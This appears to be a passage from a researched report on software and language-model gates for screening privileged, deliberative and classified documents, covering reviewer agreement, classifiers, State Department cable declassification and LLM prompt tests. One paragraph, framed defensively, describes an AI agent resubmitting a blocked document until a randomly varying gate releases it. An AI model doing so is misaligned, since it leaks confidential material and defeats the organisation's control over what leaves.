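Reviewers who judge responsiveness often agree even less. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects several published overlaps. The lowest come from a 2010 study by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, in which two new teams re-reviewed documents that a company had already sorted for the US Department of Justice. Their overlaps with the original review were 16.3% and 15.8%. In a comparison run by the law firm Redgrave, an expert and the first-pass reviewers overlapped by 32.2%.

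Agreement was somewhat higher in older TREC exercises. *Implications of Inter-Rater Agreement on a Student Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2010) cites overlaps of 42.1% to 49.4% between pairs of assessors and 30.1% among all three. Overlap is therefore likely to drop when an organisation adds a third reviewer, even if the new reviewer is as good as the others.

The last column below shows the F1 that one set of decisions would earn if the other were the answer key.

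| Who judged | What they looked for | Overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two freedom-of-information attorneys | Deliberative paragraphs | 68% | 0.81 |
| One archivist, at least two years apart | Restricted emails | 64% | 0.78 |
| Two senior attorneys | Privileged email families | 56% | 0.71 |
| One review firm, reading twice | Privileged emails | 38% | 0.55 |
| Original reviewers and two later teams | Responsive documents | 16% | 0.27–0.28 |

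The studies used different documents, and overlap depends heavily on how common the sensitive documents are, so we can't conclude that people judge sensitivity better than responsiveness.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100,000 documents, of which 4,400 are sensitive. Each reviewer catches 80% of the sensitive documents and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

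| | Sensitive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers flag | 2,816 | 38 | 2,854 |
| Only one flags | 1,408 | 3,748 | 5,156 |
| Neither flags | 176 | 91,814 | 91,990 |

The two reviewers agree on 94.8% of all the documents, but of the 8,010 that at least one of them flags, both flag only 2,854 (about 36%). Nearly three quarters of the documents they disagree on are harmless. There are so many harmless documents that a false-alarm rate of 2% produces thousands of flags, and two people making random mistakes rarely flag the same ones.

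Overlap depends partly on how common sensitive documents are, so reviewers with overlap this low don't necessarily miss most of them. If the same two people reviewed a collection in which 20% of the documents were sensitive, their overlap would rise to 57% even though their accuracy hadn't changed. This effect also raised the overlap between the freedom-of-information attorneys, who each marked more than a third of the paragraphs.

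The TREC firm was less consistent than the invented pair, even though their overlaps were similar, at 37.7% and 36%. On average, the firm marked about 14% of the 703 messages per reading. Reviewers with the invented pair's error rates would have overlapped by about 55% if they had marked that many.

Real reviewers are also unlikely to make mistakes independently. If neither person knows that a certain consultant works for the company's lawyers, both will clear the consultant's emails, and their overlap will be higher than if they had made the same number of mistakes independently. Converting an overlap figure into an error rate therefore requires someone with better information to check at least some of the documents, including ones that both reviewers cleared.

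### When a court checks the claims

Courts sometimes act as that checker. Merck, which made the painkiller Vioxx, produced more than two million documents in lawsuits over the drug and claimed privilege for about 30,000. eDiscovery Law's *Courts in camera privilege review found only 491 documents privileged of 30000* (2006) reports that the trial judge upheld only about 491 of these claims, which would mean that more than 98% failed.

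But the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the judge's review process inadequate and ordered a re-examination of 2,000 documents. Bexis (2007), a legal blogger, writes that the judge then appointed Paul Rice, a law professor and author of a leading treatise on privilege. Rice read 2,000 documents selected by Merck and 600 selected by the plaintiffs' lawyers, and let Merck respond to his tentative rulings. The judge adopted his recommendations wherever Merck didn't object and decided the rest individually, according to a case summary in the Tulane Law Review, *In re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation*.

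This second review was more careful, but it wasn't designed to estimate an error rate. Merck was supposed to choose representative documents, and the plaintiffs had an incentive to choose weak claims. Because neither side chose its documents at random, the share that Rice rejected would be weak evidence about the other 27,400.

The checks outside court found fewer unjustified claims. Geske rejected 32% of the "privileged" calls in the TREC subsample, and Christman overturned 25% of his original restrictions in later readings. One likely reason for the gap is that a company being sued gains from withholding a doubtful document, whereas an archivist or a hired reviewer has much less at stake. If an organisation trained a gate on its old privilege logs, the gate might also mark too many documents as privileged.

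A court's review also covers only one kind of error. The judge and Rice read documents that Merck had withheld, which let them find any withheld wrongly. They had no reason to check whether the two million documents Merck had handed over included privileged ones released by mistake.

### Does disagreement limit how accurate software can be?

Ellen Voorhees, who studied disagreement among TREC assessors, argued in 2000 that 65% recall at 65% precision was a "practical upper bound" for search systems, because that was the level at which people agreed with one another. The figure follows from how much the assessors' selections overlapped. If two people each mark 100 documents and have 65 in common, they have marked 135 different documents between them, so the overlap is 48% (65 of 135). That is near the top of the range for pairs of TREC assessors.

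When one fallible person supplies the answer key, disagreement between reviewers limits the score that software can get, but it doesn't directly limit how often the software is right. Even a perfect gate would score only about 65% recall against one of the invented reviewers above, because that reviewer's false alarms would count as documents the gate had missed. So a low score may reflect mistakes in the answer key.

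Cormack and Grossman make a similar argument in their paper on the archivist, treating each human judgement as evidence of whether a document is relevant rather than as the truth. Evidence from several imperfect sources can be better than evidence from any one of them, just as a majority of three fairly good reviewers is usually more reliable than one reviewer. Software that has learned from thousands of judgements may therefore correct some of the mistakes in them.

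The test used 49 topics from an early TREC collection of 567,528 documents. One assessor's decisions served as the answer key, and two other assessors had judged the same topics. The simulation software ranked the documents by likely relevance, looked up an assessor's stored judgement on each, and updated the ranking. It stopped when relevant documents became scarce. Where the software and the assessor disagreed, the other assessor's judgement decided the outcome.

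| Method | Recall | Precision | Average number of documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor reads everything | 0.57 | 0.69 | 567,528 |
| Software selects, one assessor decides | 0.55 | 0.81 | 22,911 |
| Second assessor settles disagreements | 0.64 | 0.82 | 23,662 |

The combined method beat an assessor working alone on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant, but most of the gain in recall came from the second assessor. With only one assessor, the software improved precision and greatly reduced the reading, but recall was slightly lower than when that person read everything. This makes sense because software that leaves the final decision to a person can't recover a document that the person rejects.

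Results from the 2009 TREC exercise were similar for responsiveness. Two software-assisted entries reached roughly 80% recall and 80% precision, while the human reviewers whose work formed the first answer key averaged 59.3% recall and 31.7% precision. Critics replied that those reviewers were poorly trained and understood relevance differently from the reference reviewer. They also objected that the reference reviewer knew which decisions the teams were challenging, and so may have favoured the teams. The Kaine study's blind design avoids this last problem.

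These results are enough to reject 65% as a general limit on accuracy. They don't show as clearly that software can beat a careful expert at finding sensitive documents. For the Kaine emails that needed restricting, the combined method raised precision from 0.75 to 0.80 and cut the number of emails to read from 146,594 to 38,048. But recall fell from 0.98 to 0.95, so the method would have missed more than twice as many restricted emails as Christman did on his own. Christman's decisions also supplied the training examples, the deciding votes and the answer key, so the test couldn't detect any mistake he made consistently.

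## Using keyword lists and trained classifiers

Before language models could follow a written rule, an organisation that wanted software to screen its documents had two main options. It could list words that tend to appear in sensitive documents, or label a few thousand documents and train a classifier to imitate the labels. Recent research has largely moved on to large language models, but in 2024 the US State Department was still using a trained classifier to release diplomatic cables. The older methods also fail in ways worth testing for in any screening system.

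### Keyword lists

A privilege list usually contains lawyers' names and email addresses, law firms' web domains, and words such as "counsel" and "attorney". The gate blocks any document that contains a listed term. Lawyers often shorten a term to catch its variants, so "priv*" finds "privileged" but also "private". Listing a lawyer called Smith also blocks documents that name any other Smith in the company. The gate can miss a privileged document if nobody thought to list the names in it. For example, the lawyer's warning about the late-delivery penalties might get through if the company hired her firm last month.

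Gronvall, Keeling and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms*, tested a list of more than 5,500 terms on documents from a real case. Attorneys had reviewed all 8,715,165 documents and marked 536,788 of them (6.2%) as privileged. The list found 94.7% of the privileged documents (recall), and 20.4% of the documents it flagged were privileged (precision).

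This recall is far higher than that of any 2010 TREC run, but the list flagged nearly 2.5 million documents, or 29% of the collection, and about two million of those weren't privileged. It still missed about 28,000 privileged documents. The true number may be higher, because the misses were counted using the attorneys' decisions, and the attorneys, like the list, could overlook a privileged document that contains no lawyer's name or legal word.

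For 1,717 of the terms, fewer than 1% of the documents each term hit were privileged. Together, these terms hit only 1.1% of all the privileged documents, so dropping them would have lowered recall by at most 1.1 percentage points. Some broad words did much better than lawyers expect. About half of the documents containing "counsel*" or "attorney*" were privileged. A builder can find unhelpful terms by labelling a sample of the documents that each term hits.

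### Classifiers that learn from words

A trained classifier gives each word a weight instead of treating every listed word as decisive. The usual method in legal review is logistic regression, which calculates a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x measures how often a word appears in the document, each w is that word's weight, and b is a starting value. Training adjusts b and the weights until the scores match the human labels as closely as possible. Suppose b is −3, "counsel" has a weight of 2, "liability" 1.5 and "invoice" −1, and each x is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. A message containing "counsel" and "liability" scores 0.62, while one containing "counsel" and "invoice" scores 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate would block only the first message.

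Gronvall and colleagues trained a model of this kind on 14,613 documents from the same case. They ranked the terms in the keyword list by their precision in a labelled sample so that they could compare the list with the model at several thresholds.

| | Keyword list | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at about 95% recall | 23.3% | 10.1% |
| Recall at 50% precision | 47.1% | 57.3% |
| Recall at 75% precision | 8.1% | 4.7% |

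The model would have had to flag about five million documents, more than half the collection, to match the list's recall. Its training documents may have put it at a disadvantage, since 13,030 of them were keyword hits or came from the same families as keyword hits. They therefore included few examples of the documents that the list misses.

Even so, the classifier found 11,090 privileged documents that contained none of the list's 5,500 terms. To find them, reviewers would have had to read 89,687 extra documents, or about eight for each privileged one. Adding them to the privileged documents the list found would raise recall from 94.7% to about 96.8%. An organisation that already has a good list can probably gain more by running a classifier on the documents the list doesn't flag than by replacing the list.

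A classifier that uses only the words of a message has no information about who received it, so it would give the same score to all four versions of the purchasing manager's question about the invoice.

### Adding senders and recipients

Vinjumur tried to supply some of the missing information by treating the Enron emails as a network, with people as points and emails as links between them. The method calculates what share of the labelled emails from one person to another were privileged. It then spreads these values through the network, so that people score higher if they often write to others with high scores. This works much like PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links pointing to them.

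A person's network score depends on their having appeared in the training emails. In Vinjumur's review prototype, 56% of senders and recipients had not appeared in either set of training emails, although all the emails came from one company's collection. The software estimated a newcomer's score from the people they wrote to, or used the average for the whole network if those people were also new. This gave 94% of senders and recipients a score, but many of the scores were guesses about people with no labelled history. Vinjumur also had to match people across different addresses, such as Mark Taylor's at enron.com and ees.com, and the matching was 83% accurate.

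A staff directory and a list of outside law firms would fill some of these gaps more reliably.

### Should experts label the training documents?

Vinjumur also tested whose labels a privilege classifier should learn from, using three training sets of 279 email families each. The first contained mostly contested emails labeled by Geske, the reference reviewer. The second contained the same emails with the review firm's labels, and the third contained other emails, chosen at random, with the firm's labels. For each set, Vinjumur trained one classifier on words, one on the network and one on both, then scored all nine against Geske's decisions on 252 other families.

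Classifiers trained on the randomly chosen emails with the firm's labels generally did best. Using Geske's labels instead of the firm's on the same emails significantly improved recall, but only for the classifier that used both words and the network. Vinjumur's explanation for the first result is that the contested emails were poor examples of the collection as a whole because they were unusually hard or served the competing teams' interests.

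With so few test families, the margins of error were wide. The experiment also lacked a set of random emails labelled by Geske, which might have done better than all three. Still, if an expert has time for only a few hundred documents, the builder should probably use that time on the test set and have less senior reviewers label a random sample for training. A mistake in the test set distorts the error rate that the organisation relies on, which is worse than one wrong label among many training examples.

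### Neural networks

The word "legal" in an automatic email footer is almost no help in telling whether the message is privileged. In *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) tried to separate such uses from meaningful ones with a convolutional network, which learns patterns in short runs of neighbouring words, here two at a time.

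The researchers trained a separate network for each of the terms "attorney*", "counsel*", "legal" and "privi*" in each of three cases. Each network scored every appearance of its term in a document, using the 20 words on either side, and the document received the highest score. The attorneys had labelled only whole documents, so the researchers removed the footers from privileged documents and treated every remaining appearance of the term in them as privileged.

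The table shows precision when the threshold is low enough to catch 75% of the privileged documents that contain the term.

| Case | Documents | Privileged | Precision of the term alone | Precision with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360,531 | 13.0% | 29–38% | 92–96% |
| B | 397,289 | 3.6% | 4–10% | 25–47% |
| C | 8,715,165 | 6.2% | 26–51% | 88–96% |

The networks greatly reduced false alarms in all three cases, but the results for case B were much worse. Low prevalence explains only part of the gap. In case C, 43% of the documents containing "attorney*" were privileged, compared with 8% in case B. If the network had wrongly flagged unprivileged documents at the same rate in both cases, its precision in case B would have been about 64%. It was 36%, so the false-alarm rate was about three times as high as in case C. A vendor that reported only cases A and C would have given a misleading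 idea of what to expect in case B.

The more complex method also brought little benefit. The networks beat logistic regression in almost every comparison, but Keeling and colleagues say the improvements weren't significant. One reason may be that the words around a keyword often don't show whether the document is privileged. In case A, about 44% of the appearances of "privi*" that the researchers had treated as privileged had wording very similar to appearances in harmless documents.

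The next step was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 after training it on a large amount of general text. Developers can adapt it to a narrow task with labelled examples. *An Empirical Study on Transfer Learning for Privilege Review* (Zhao, Ye and Yang, 2021) compared BERT with logistic regression on documents from two telecoms cases and one healthcare case. When the training and test documents came from the same case, BERT had higher recall but lower precision in all three cases. Recall rose from 67% to 82% in the first telecoms case, from 9% to 21% in the second, and from 66% to 74% in the healthcare case.

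BERT could process only the first 512 word pieces of a document, at most a few hundred words. Zhao and colleagues cut off the rest, so their classifier could not have found legal advice on page nine of a report.

### Moving a classifier to a new case

Zhao and colleagues then tested each classifier on the cases it hadn't learned from. An organisation does much the same when it buys a ready-made gate or extends one to another department. These are the results for BERT:

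| Tested on | Trained on | Recall | Precision | Precision at 75% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First telecoms case | Same case | 82% | 82% | 88% |
| | Second telecoms case | 31% | 92% | 65% |
| | Healthcare case | 23% | 64% | 38% |
| Second telecoms case | Same case | 21% | 55% | 12% |
| | First telecoms case | 17% | 32% | 8% |
| | Healthcare case | 6% | 22% | 7% |
| Healthcare case | Same case | 74% | 83% | 82% |
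| | First telecoms case | 1% | 52% | 20% |
| | Second telecoms case | 1% | 64% | 19% |

Recall fell every time, and in the healthcare case it dropped from 74% to 1%. The last column helps to show whether a classifier still ranks privileged documents above harmless ones but scores them too low for the old threshold. This problem seems to explain much of the drop when BERT moved from the second telecoms case to the first, because lowering the threshold to catch 75% of the privileged documents still gave 65% precision.

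In the healthcare case, the telecoms classifiers ranked documents barely better than chance. About 18% of the test documents were privileged, so blocking documents at random would have had a precision of about 18%. The classifiers' precision was 19% and 20%. Changing the threshold can't fix such a poor ranking, so the organisation would need to train on healthcare documents. It would also need labelled healthcare documents to discover the problem.

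A classifier trained on one case can still help find clear examples in another. Before training their main model, Gronvall and colleagues trained a small model on 1,338 documents from a similar case and used it to pick 1,000 documents from the new case. Of those documents and the others in their families, 88% were privileged. But a classifier can be highly precise among its top-scoring documents while missing most of the sensitive ones, so a demonstration that shows only its best finds is weak evidence that it will catch the rest.

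### Classifiers for government records

Governments also need to identify sensitive documents when they open their archives. In the UK, Graham McDonald, Craig Macdonald and Iadh Ounis of the University of Glasgow trained classifiers to find government documents that might be exempt from release under the freedom-of-information law, including under its exemptions for personal information and international relations. They added features for grammar and meaning to the usual word counts. The international relations exemption depends largely on whether disclosure would be likely to harm those relations, so a document's text gives a classifier only indirect evidence of whether the exemption applies.

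The US State Department has used a classifier on a much larger scale. It must review classified diplomatic cables, the messages between Washington and its overseas posts, because most become public after 25 years unless a reviewer exempts them. Jeffery Charlston, who ran the department's review division, described the project for the American Historical Association (2023). Data scientists trained the classifier on reviewers' decisions about 1995 and 1996 cables, then compared its decisions on 1997 cables with those reviewers had already made.

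The classifier gave each cable a score from 0 to 1. It released cables scoring below 0.01, exempted those above 0.90 and left the rest for a person to review. The table uses figures from the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023). The split in the middle row is calculated from the department's statement that 3.47% of the cables were exempt, so it may be off by a few cables.

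| Classifier's decision | Reviewers had released | Reviewers had exempted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 48,361 | 346 | 48,707 |
| Leave for a person | 26,791 | 1,642 | 28,433 |
| Exempt | 164 | 719 | 883 |
| Total | 75,316 | 2,707 | 78,023 |

Charlston reported that the classifier's release decisions were correct 99.29% of the time. The other 0.71% of the released cables (the elusion rate) should have stayed secret, according to the reviewers. But those 346 cables were about 13% of all the exempt ones, and the system would have wrongly released them even if people had correctly judged every cable left to them.

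The department also compared the classifier's accuracy of 98.97% with the 96.53% that releasing every cable would have achieved. The first figure covers only the 49,590 cables that the classifier decided, while the second covers all 78,023, including the harder ones. Releasing all the decided cables would have been right 97.9% of the time, so the real gain was about one percentage point. According to the Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), officials at a public meeting described the result as around 96% agreement with human reviewers, which is about what releasing every cable would have scored.

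When the classifier and a reviewer disagree, the reviewer may be wrong. Eric Stein, one of the officials responsible, told the meeting that the project team had assumed the earlier reviews were perfect, which he acknowledged was a risk. Some of the 346 cables may have been harmless, and the test couldn't detect mistakes that the reviewers and the classifier both made.

### What happened when the system went live

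In 2023 the department used the classifier on 121,536 cables from 1998, after retraining it on a sample that people had reviewed. The classifier marked 72,891 for release and 1,427 as exempt, and left 47,218 undecided. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues report in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (2024) that reviewers agreed with 99.9% of a sample of 1,587 releases and with 86.9% of the exemptions. After further retraining, the classifier left only 8% of the cables undecided.

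In a second check, reviewers agreed with the classifier on 99.5% of 2,037 releases but only 58.1% of 405 exemptions, where the team had expected 85%. Stehle and colleagues attribute the low figure to reviewers who had misread the guidance. These reviewers wanted to release cables that the classifier would have exempted. If they also checked the releases, they may have been too lenient there, which would make the 99.5% too high.

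Even 99.5% agreement allows a substantial number of leaks. The department accepted the classifier's decision on about 80% of the cables, or roughly 97,000. If 0.5% of those should have stayed secret, the department wrongly released about 490. It exempted about 2,400, so the miss rate would be about 17%. This estimate rests on only about ten disagreements in the sample, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 27%.

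Reviewers checked every exemption but only a small sample of the releases. This suits a programme meant to open old records, because it guards against unnecessary secrecy. An organisation worried mainly about leaks would want to focus more of its checking on the releases.

The department also chose material that was unusually easy to classify. Cables have a consistent format, and the department had years of earlier decisions to train the model on. Stein said the model would probably start to fail on an email with two or three different kinds of attachment, which is common on a company's shared drive. Charlston added that classified information from other agencies caused problems for the classifier.

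By June 2024 the system was in full use and had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department was also working on a version for other files and designing a dashboard to monitor performance. These appear to be the latest public figures, so it isn't clear how widely the department uses the system in 2026. The advisory committee of historians, which used to receive updates on declassification, had its September and December 2025 meetings cancelled, according to PRIA's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025).

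The standard for release has also kept changing. Powers (2026) announced in *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* that in June 2026 the department widened the range of older information that other agencies can release without consulting it. A classifier trained on past decisions keeps applying the old standard until someone labels new examples and retrains it.

Large language models avoid part of this problem because a builder can change the written rule without labelling a new training set. Larooij and Graus took this approach with the deliberative process privilege. Government use of AI is also spreading beyond cables. The US health department was testing AI on freedom-of-information requests by November, according to Robles (2026) in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*. Dent (2026) warned in *The US government plans to use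 AI to help redact documents* that government use of AI could lead agencies to withhold even more.

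## Testing language models as document reviewers

To screen documents with a large language model, a builder sends it each document along with written instructions, called a prompt. The prompt states the rule, much like the protocol that lawyers give new reviewers, and asks for a label such as "block" or "release". The builder doesn't need labelled documents to train the model, but still needs some to measure how often it is wrong.

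Builders can add a few correctly labeled documents to this basic prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. They can also ask the model to work through the rule one condition at a time before it picks a label, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. For the lawyer's warning about the late-delivery penalties, the model would first determine whether a lawyer wrote it, whether its main purpose was legal advice and who has received it. Some builders send the answer to a second copy of the model to check for mistakes. All of these additions make each decision slower and more expensive, and some make the results worse.

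### Eight prompts for the White House files

Larooij and Graus tried eight prompts on the 4,502 Clinton White House sentences described earlier, which came from the files of two officials, Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice. Earlier researchers had labelled 1,291 of them (29%) as deliberative, meaning roughly that they offer advice before a decision.

Each prompt went to two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a low-cost commercial model that Google runs on its own servers. Qwen3.5 9B is small enough to run on a single graphics card, so an agency could use it without sending unreviewed files to another company.

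The plain prompt asked whether the sentence would count as deliberative under the freedom-of-information law, without defining the term. Two other prompts added five labelled examples, chosen at random or from "hard" sentences that the model had misclassified with the plain prompt. The reasoning prompts supplied a definition and the steps for applying it. In the voting method, a second copy of the model was given the first copy's answer before giving its own, and a third copy broke ties. In the critic method, the second copy looked for flaws in the first copy's reasoning, and a third decided the answer if they disagreed.

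| Prompt | Qwen recall | Qwen precision | Gemini recall | Gemini precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.458 | 0.708 | 0.808 | 0.554 |
| Random examples | 0.603 | 0.580 | 0.654 | 0.581 |
| Hard examples | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.637 | 0.652 |
| Reasoning steps | 0.746 | 0.542 | 0.778 | 0.507 |
| Reasoning and hard examples | 0.800 | 0.542 | 0.760 | 0.558 |
| Voting | 0.400 | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.564 |
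| Reasoning and critic | 0.477 | 0.539 | 0.738 | 0.540 |
| Reasoning, hard examples and critic | 0.456 | 0.561 | 0.734 | 0.553 |

With the plain prompt, Qwen missed more than half of the deliberative sentences. Adding reasoning steps and hard examples to the prompt raised its recall to 0.800, almost as high as Gemini's best. Qwen found about 1,033 deliberative sentences instead of 591, but its false alarms rose from about 244 to 873. Much of the improvement therefore came from flagging more sentences overall, deliberative or not, and with the best prompt Qwen flagged 42% of the collection.

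Gemini had its highest recall with the plain prompt, and adding examples lowered it to about 0.65. A prompt that helps one model can evidently hurt another, so a developer who switches models needs to retest the prompt.

### Why the critic made things worse

Second opinions lowered the recall of the small model, Qwen. Voting cut it from 0.458 to 0.400. Adding a critic to the reasoning prompt cut it from 0.746 to 0.477, with no gain in precision.

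Larooij and Graus looked at 1,538 cases in which the judge agreed with the critic rather than the first answer. The totals match the change in Qwen's results when the critic was added to the reasoning prompt.

| Change made by critic and judge | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From deliberative to not deliberative | 611 | 476 |
| From not deliberative to deliberative | 129 | 322 |

Slightly more than half of these changes were wrong. The critic and judge also cleared sentences more than twice as often as they flagged them, which removed 476 correct flags.

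If the builder had let the critic add flags but never remove them, recall would have been about 85% and precision about 49%. Such a critic can't cause a leak that the first answer would have prevented. The voting and critic methods had much less effect on Gemini, so a more capable model may make a better critic.

### Comparison with trained classifiers

Larooij and Graus report that in an earlier experiment on this kind of material, GPT-3.5 did no better than traditional classifiers. Their own results are better, by an amount that depends on which measure matters most.

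BERT, the comparison model, had a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.73. Both language models had higher recall with their best prompts, but their highest F1 with any prompt was 0.66, compared with BERT's 0.72. Larooij and Graus gave more weight to recall because failing to redact something sensitive can do more harm than redacting too much. But lowering BERT's threshold could also have raised its recall. The comparison doesn't show BERT's precision at 80% recall, so it doesn't establish which method better separates the two kinds of sentence.

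BERT also had an easier test. The earlier researchers had pooled all the sentences, trained BERT on nine tenths of them and tested it on the rest, so it could learn from other sentences in the same documents. The language models saw at most five examples, all from other batches of files. BERT can lose nearly all its recall on unfamiliar documents, as the telecoms and healthcare cases showed.

The language models had a clear advantage on the batch where the trained classifiers had performed worst. With reasoning and hard examples, Gemini reached a recall of 0.827 and Qwen 0.754, compared with 0.60 for logistic regression and 0.57 for BERT. Precision stayed roughly the same. Gemini reached a recall of 0.796 with the plain prompt, so the longer prompt helped it slightly on this batch.

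About 85% of the sentences that all eight methods correctly marked as deliberative contained a first-person word such as "I" or "we", compared with 35% of the sentences that all eight correctly cleared. Words such as "could" and "should" appeared in 75% of the first group and 17% of the second. A builder should therefore test the gate on advice that doesn't use such words. This analysis covered only sentences that every method got right, so it doesn't show whether the missed sentences lacked these words.

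### When the same document gets different answers

A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing from a list of likely next words. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. Larooij and Graus set it to zero so that the model would always choose the most likely word.

The same prompt can produce different answers. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested leading models on 500 difficult questions drawn from US federal court cases and found that some models were unstable even at temperature zero. One possible reason is that computers round numbers differently when they add them in a different order, and a busy cloud service may spread the same request across different machines. If two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model gives. The economist Lars Vilhuber adds that a provider may update a model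 without telling its users.

A gate might therefore release the lawyer's email on Tuesday but block it on Thursday. An agent that can resubmit a blocked document also gets more chances to get it through. If the gate wrongly releases a certain email on 20% of runs, and the runs are independent, an agent that tries five times will succeed about 67% of the time. The gate should store its first decision and reuse it until the document, the recipient or the rule changes.

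Huffman, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the Randomness of Large Language Models (LLM) in Text Classification Tasks*, studied this variation in a search for documents protected by attorney-client privilege. They found that language models could identify such documents effectively and that the randomness settings made very little difference to overall performance. They also developed a method that uses the variation between runs to improve accuracy significantly. The abstract gives no figures for these effects, so a builder could try the method but could not estimate an error rate from the abstract.

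Randomness hardly affects the overall score but can still be useful, because two runs with the same recall can miss different documents. If each run misses 20 privileged documents, but not the same 20, a builder who combines them can recover some of what each run missed.

The simplest ways to combine runs are to take a majority vote or to block a document if any run flags it. This invented example assumes three independent runs.

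| Document | Blocked by one run | Blocked by majority of three | Blocked if any of three flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, flagged on 70% of runs | 70% | 78% | 97% |
| Harmless, flagged on 10% of runs | 10% | 3% | 27% |
| Sensitive, never flagged | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A majority vote modestly reduces both kinds of error in this example. Blocking a document if any run flags it prevents many more leaks but nearly triples the false alarms. Neither method helps when the model misreads a document every time, so combining runs will probably help most with borderline documents. The White House experiment used a different voting method, in which the second copy of the model had already seen the first copy's answer.

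### What is known about commercial privilege tools

Several companies now sell language-model tools for privilege review, but they have published little evidence of how often the tools are wrong. Relativity, whose software many law firms use to review documents, sells one called aiR for Privilege. Relativity designed the tool to favour recall, according to its documentation, *Prioritize documents for review*.

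The most useful public account is Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), which describes the law firm's use of the tool in an antitrust case with a collection of roughly 500,000 documents. Before the tool could review any of them, a lawyer at the firm spent almost two weeks identifying the people and organisations in the documents. For each lawyer, law firm and outsider, Arnold & Porter had to decide whether that party's presence on a message supported privilege, broke it or made no difference.

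The tool then flagged potentially privileged documents broadly, and people had to check many of its decisions. It sorted some documents into in-between categories, such as one for messages to or from a lawyer with no apparent legal advice and another for messages with legal jargon but no apparent lawyer. Arnold & Porter found these categories more useful than the written explanations. The firm estimates that it saved about 75% of the cost of having contract lawyers read everything, but it does not report recall or precision.

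Relativity reports in *Fortune 100 Telecom Company Cuts Review Time by 80%* that aiR for Privilege achieved 99% recall and 91% precision on 93,000 documents for another client. This would be far better than any result in the 2010 TREC exercise, but the figures come from the seller and cover only one project.

Relativity also reports that the tool caught more than 5,000 privileged documents that human reviewers had missed. Someone must have overruled those reviewers to decide that the documents were privileged. If that person had seen the tool's answers first, their decisions may favour the tool. To judge the claim, a buyer would need to know who made the final decisions, what they had seen, and whether they also checked documents that both the tool and the reviewers had cleared.

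Amazon Web Services announced on 30 November that its AI workspace, Quick, could support privilege assessment, and the e-discovery company Epiq connected its own products to Quick. Robinson (2026), in *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures*, notes that neither company's announcement included an error rate for privilege assessment.

Percipient, a legal services provider, tested ten model variants on a 78-document task that included marking which documents were privileged and writing a privilege log. Nine of the ten scored within eight points of each other, according to ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy*. But Percipient published only a combined score, so a model could have done well overall while missing many privileged documents.

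### The Redgrave comparison

The most detailed public comparison of a language-model tool with an ordinary legal review measures responsiveness, not privilege. In June, Redgrave, a law firm that specialises in e-discovery, tested another Relativity product, aiR for Review, on 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid industry. According to Keeling's *Results Are In*, a document counted as responsive only if it contained evidence about whether the company had complied with federal requirements, violated them or recklessly disregarded them. Mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

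One lawyer wrote the prompts for aiR. For comparison, 24 contract lawyers reviewed documents using active learning, in which software keeps re-ranking the documents as people label them. Cimplifi supplied these reviewers, and its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) states that they didn't know they were part of a study. A subject expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and found 73 responsive. The ranges in the table show the uncertainty from sampling.

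| | aiR for Review | Active learning and contract lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Responsive documents found in the sample | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
| Harmless documents flagged in the sample | 160 | 73 |
| Human working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

aiR found more of the responsive documents and needed far less human time, but more than seven in ten of the documents it flagged weren't responsive. A gate with the same rates would let about one sensitive document in eight through, and most of its blocks would be false alarms.

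The contract lawyers' own quality check reported 100% recall, which suggested that they had found every responsive document. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that this check sampled the documents the process had set aside. It could not detect when a reviewer had wrongly rejected a responsive document, and each such rejection also became training data for the software. The expert's sample of the whole collection did detect these mistakes and put recall at 64%.

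The expert also made mistakes. Redgrave later showed him the tool's reasoning on 151 documents that aiR had flagged and he had rejected. He changed 10 to responsive, so by his revised judgment, he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. Counting those 10 as responsive raises aiR's recall to about 89% and its precision to 33%. But he rechecked only documents where changing his mind would improve aiR's scores. Cameron also notes that no independent reviewer checked whether the tool's reasoning was right or merely persuasive.

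### Why two critics call the results incomparable

Cormack and Grossman reanalysed Redgrave's data in October and argued that the two headline results can't be compared directly. Their main objection is that aiR made the final decision in one process and contract lawyers made it in the other. aiR's figures count every document it flagged, whereas the other figures count only documents that the software selected and a contract lawyer then judged responsive. The contract lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so better software couldn't have raised the recall of that process much.

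When Cormack and Grossman applied the same condition to both tools, aiR's lead in recall disappeared.

| Who makes the final decision | aiR recall | Active learning recall |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 87.7% | 97.2% |
| Software, then contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64.4% |

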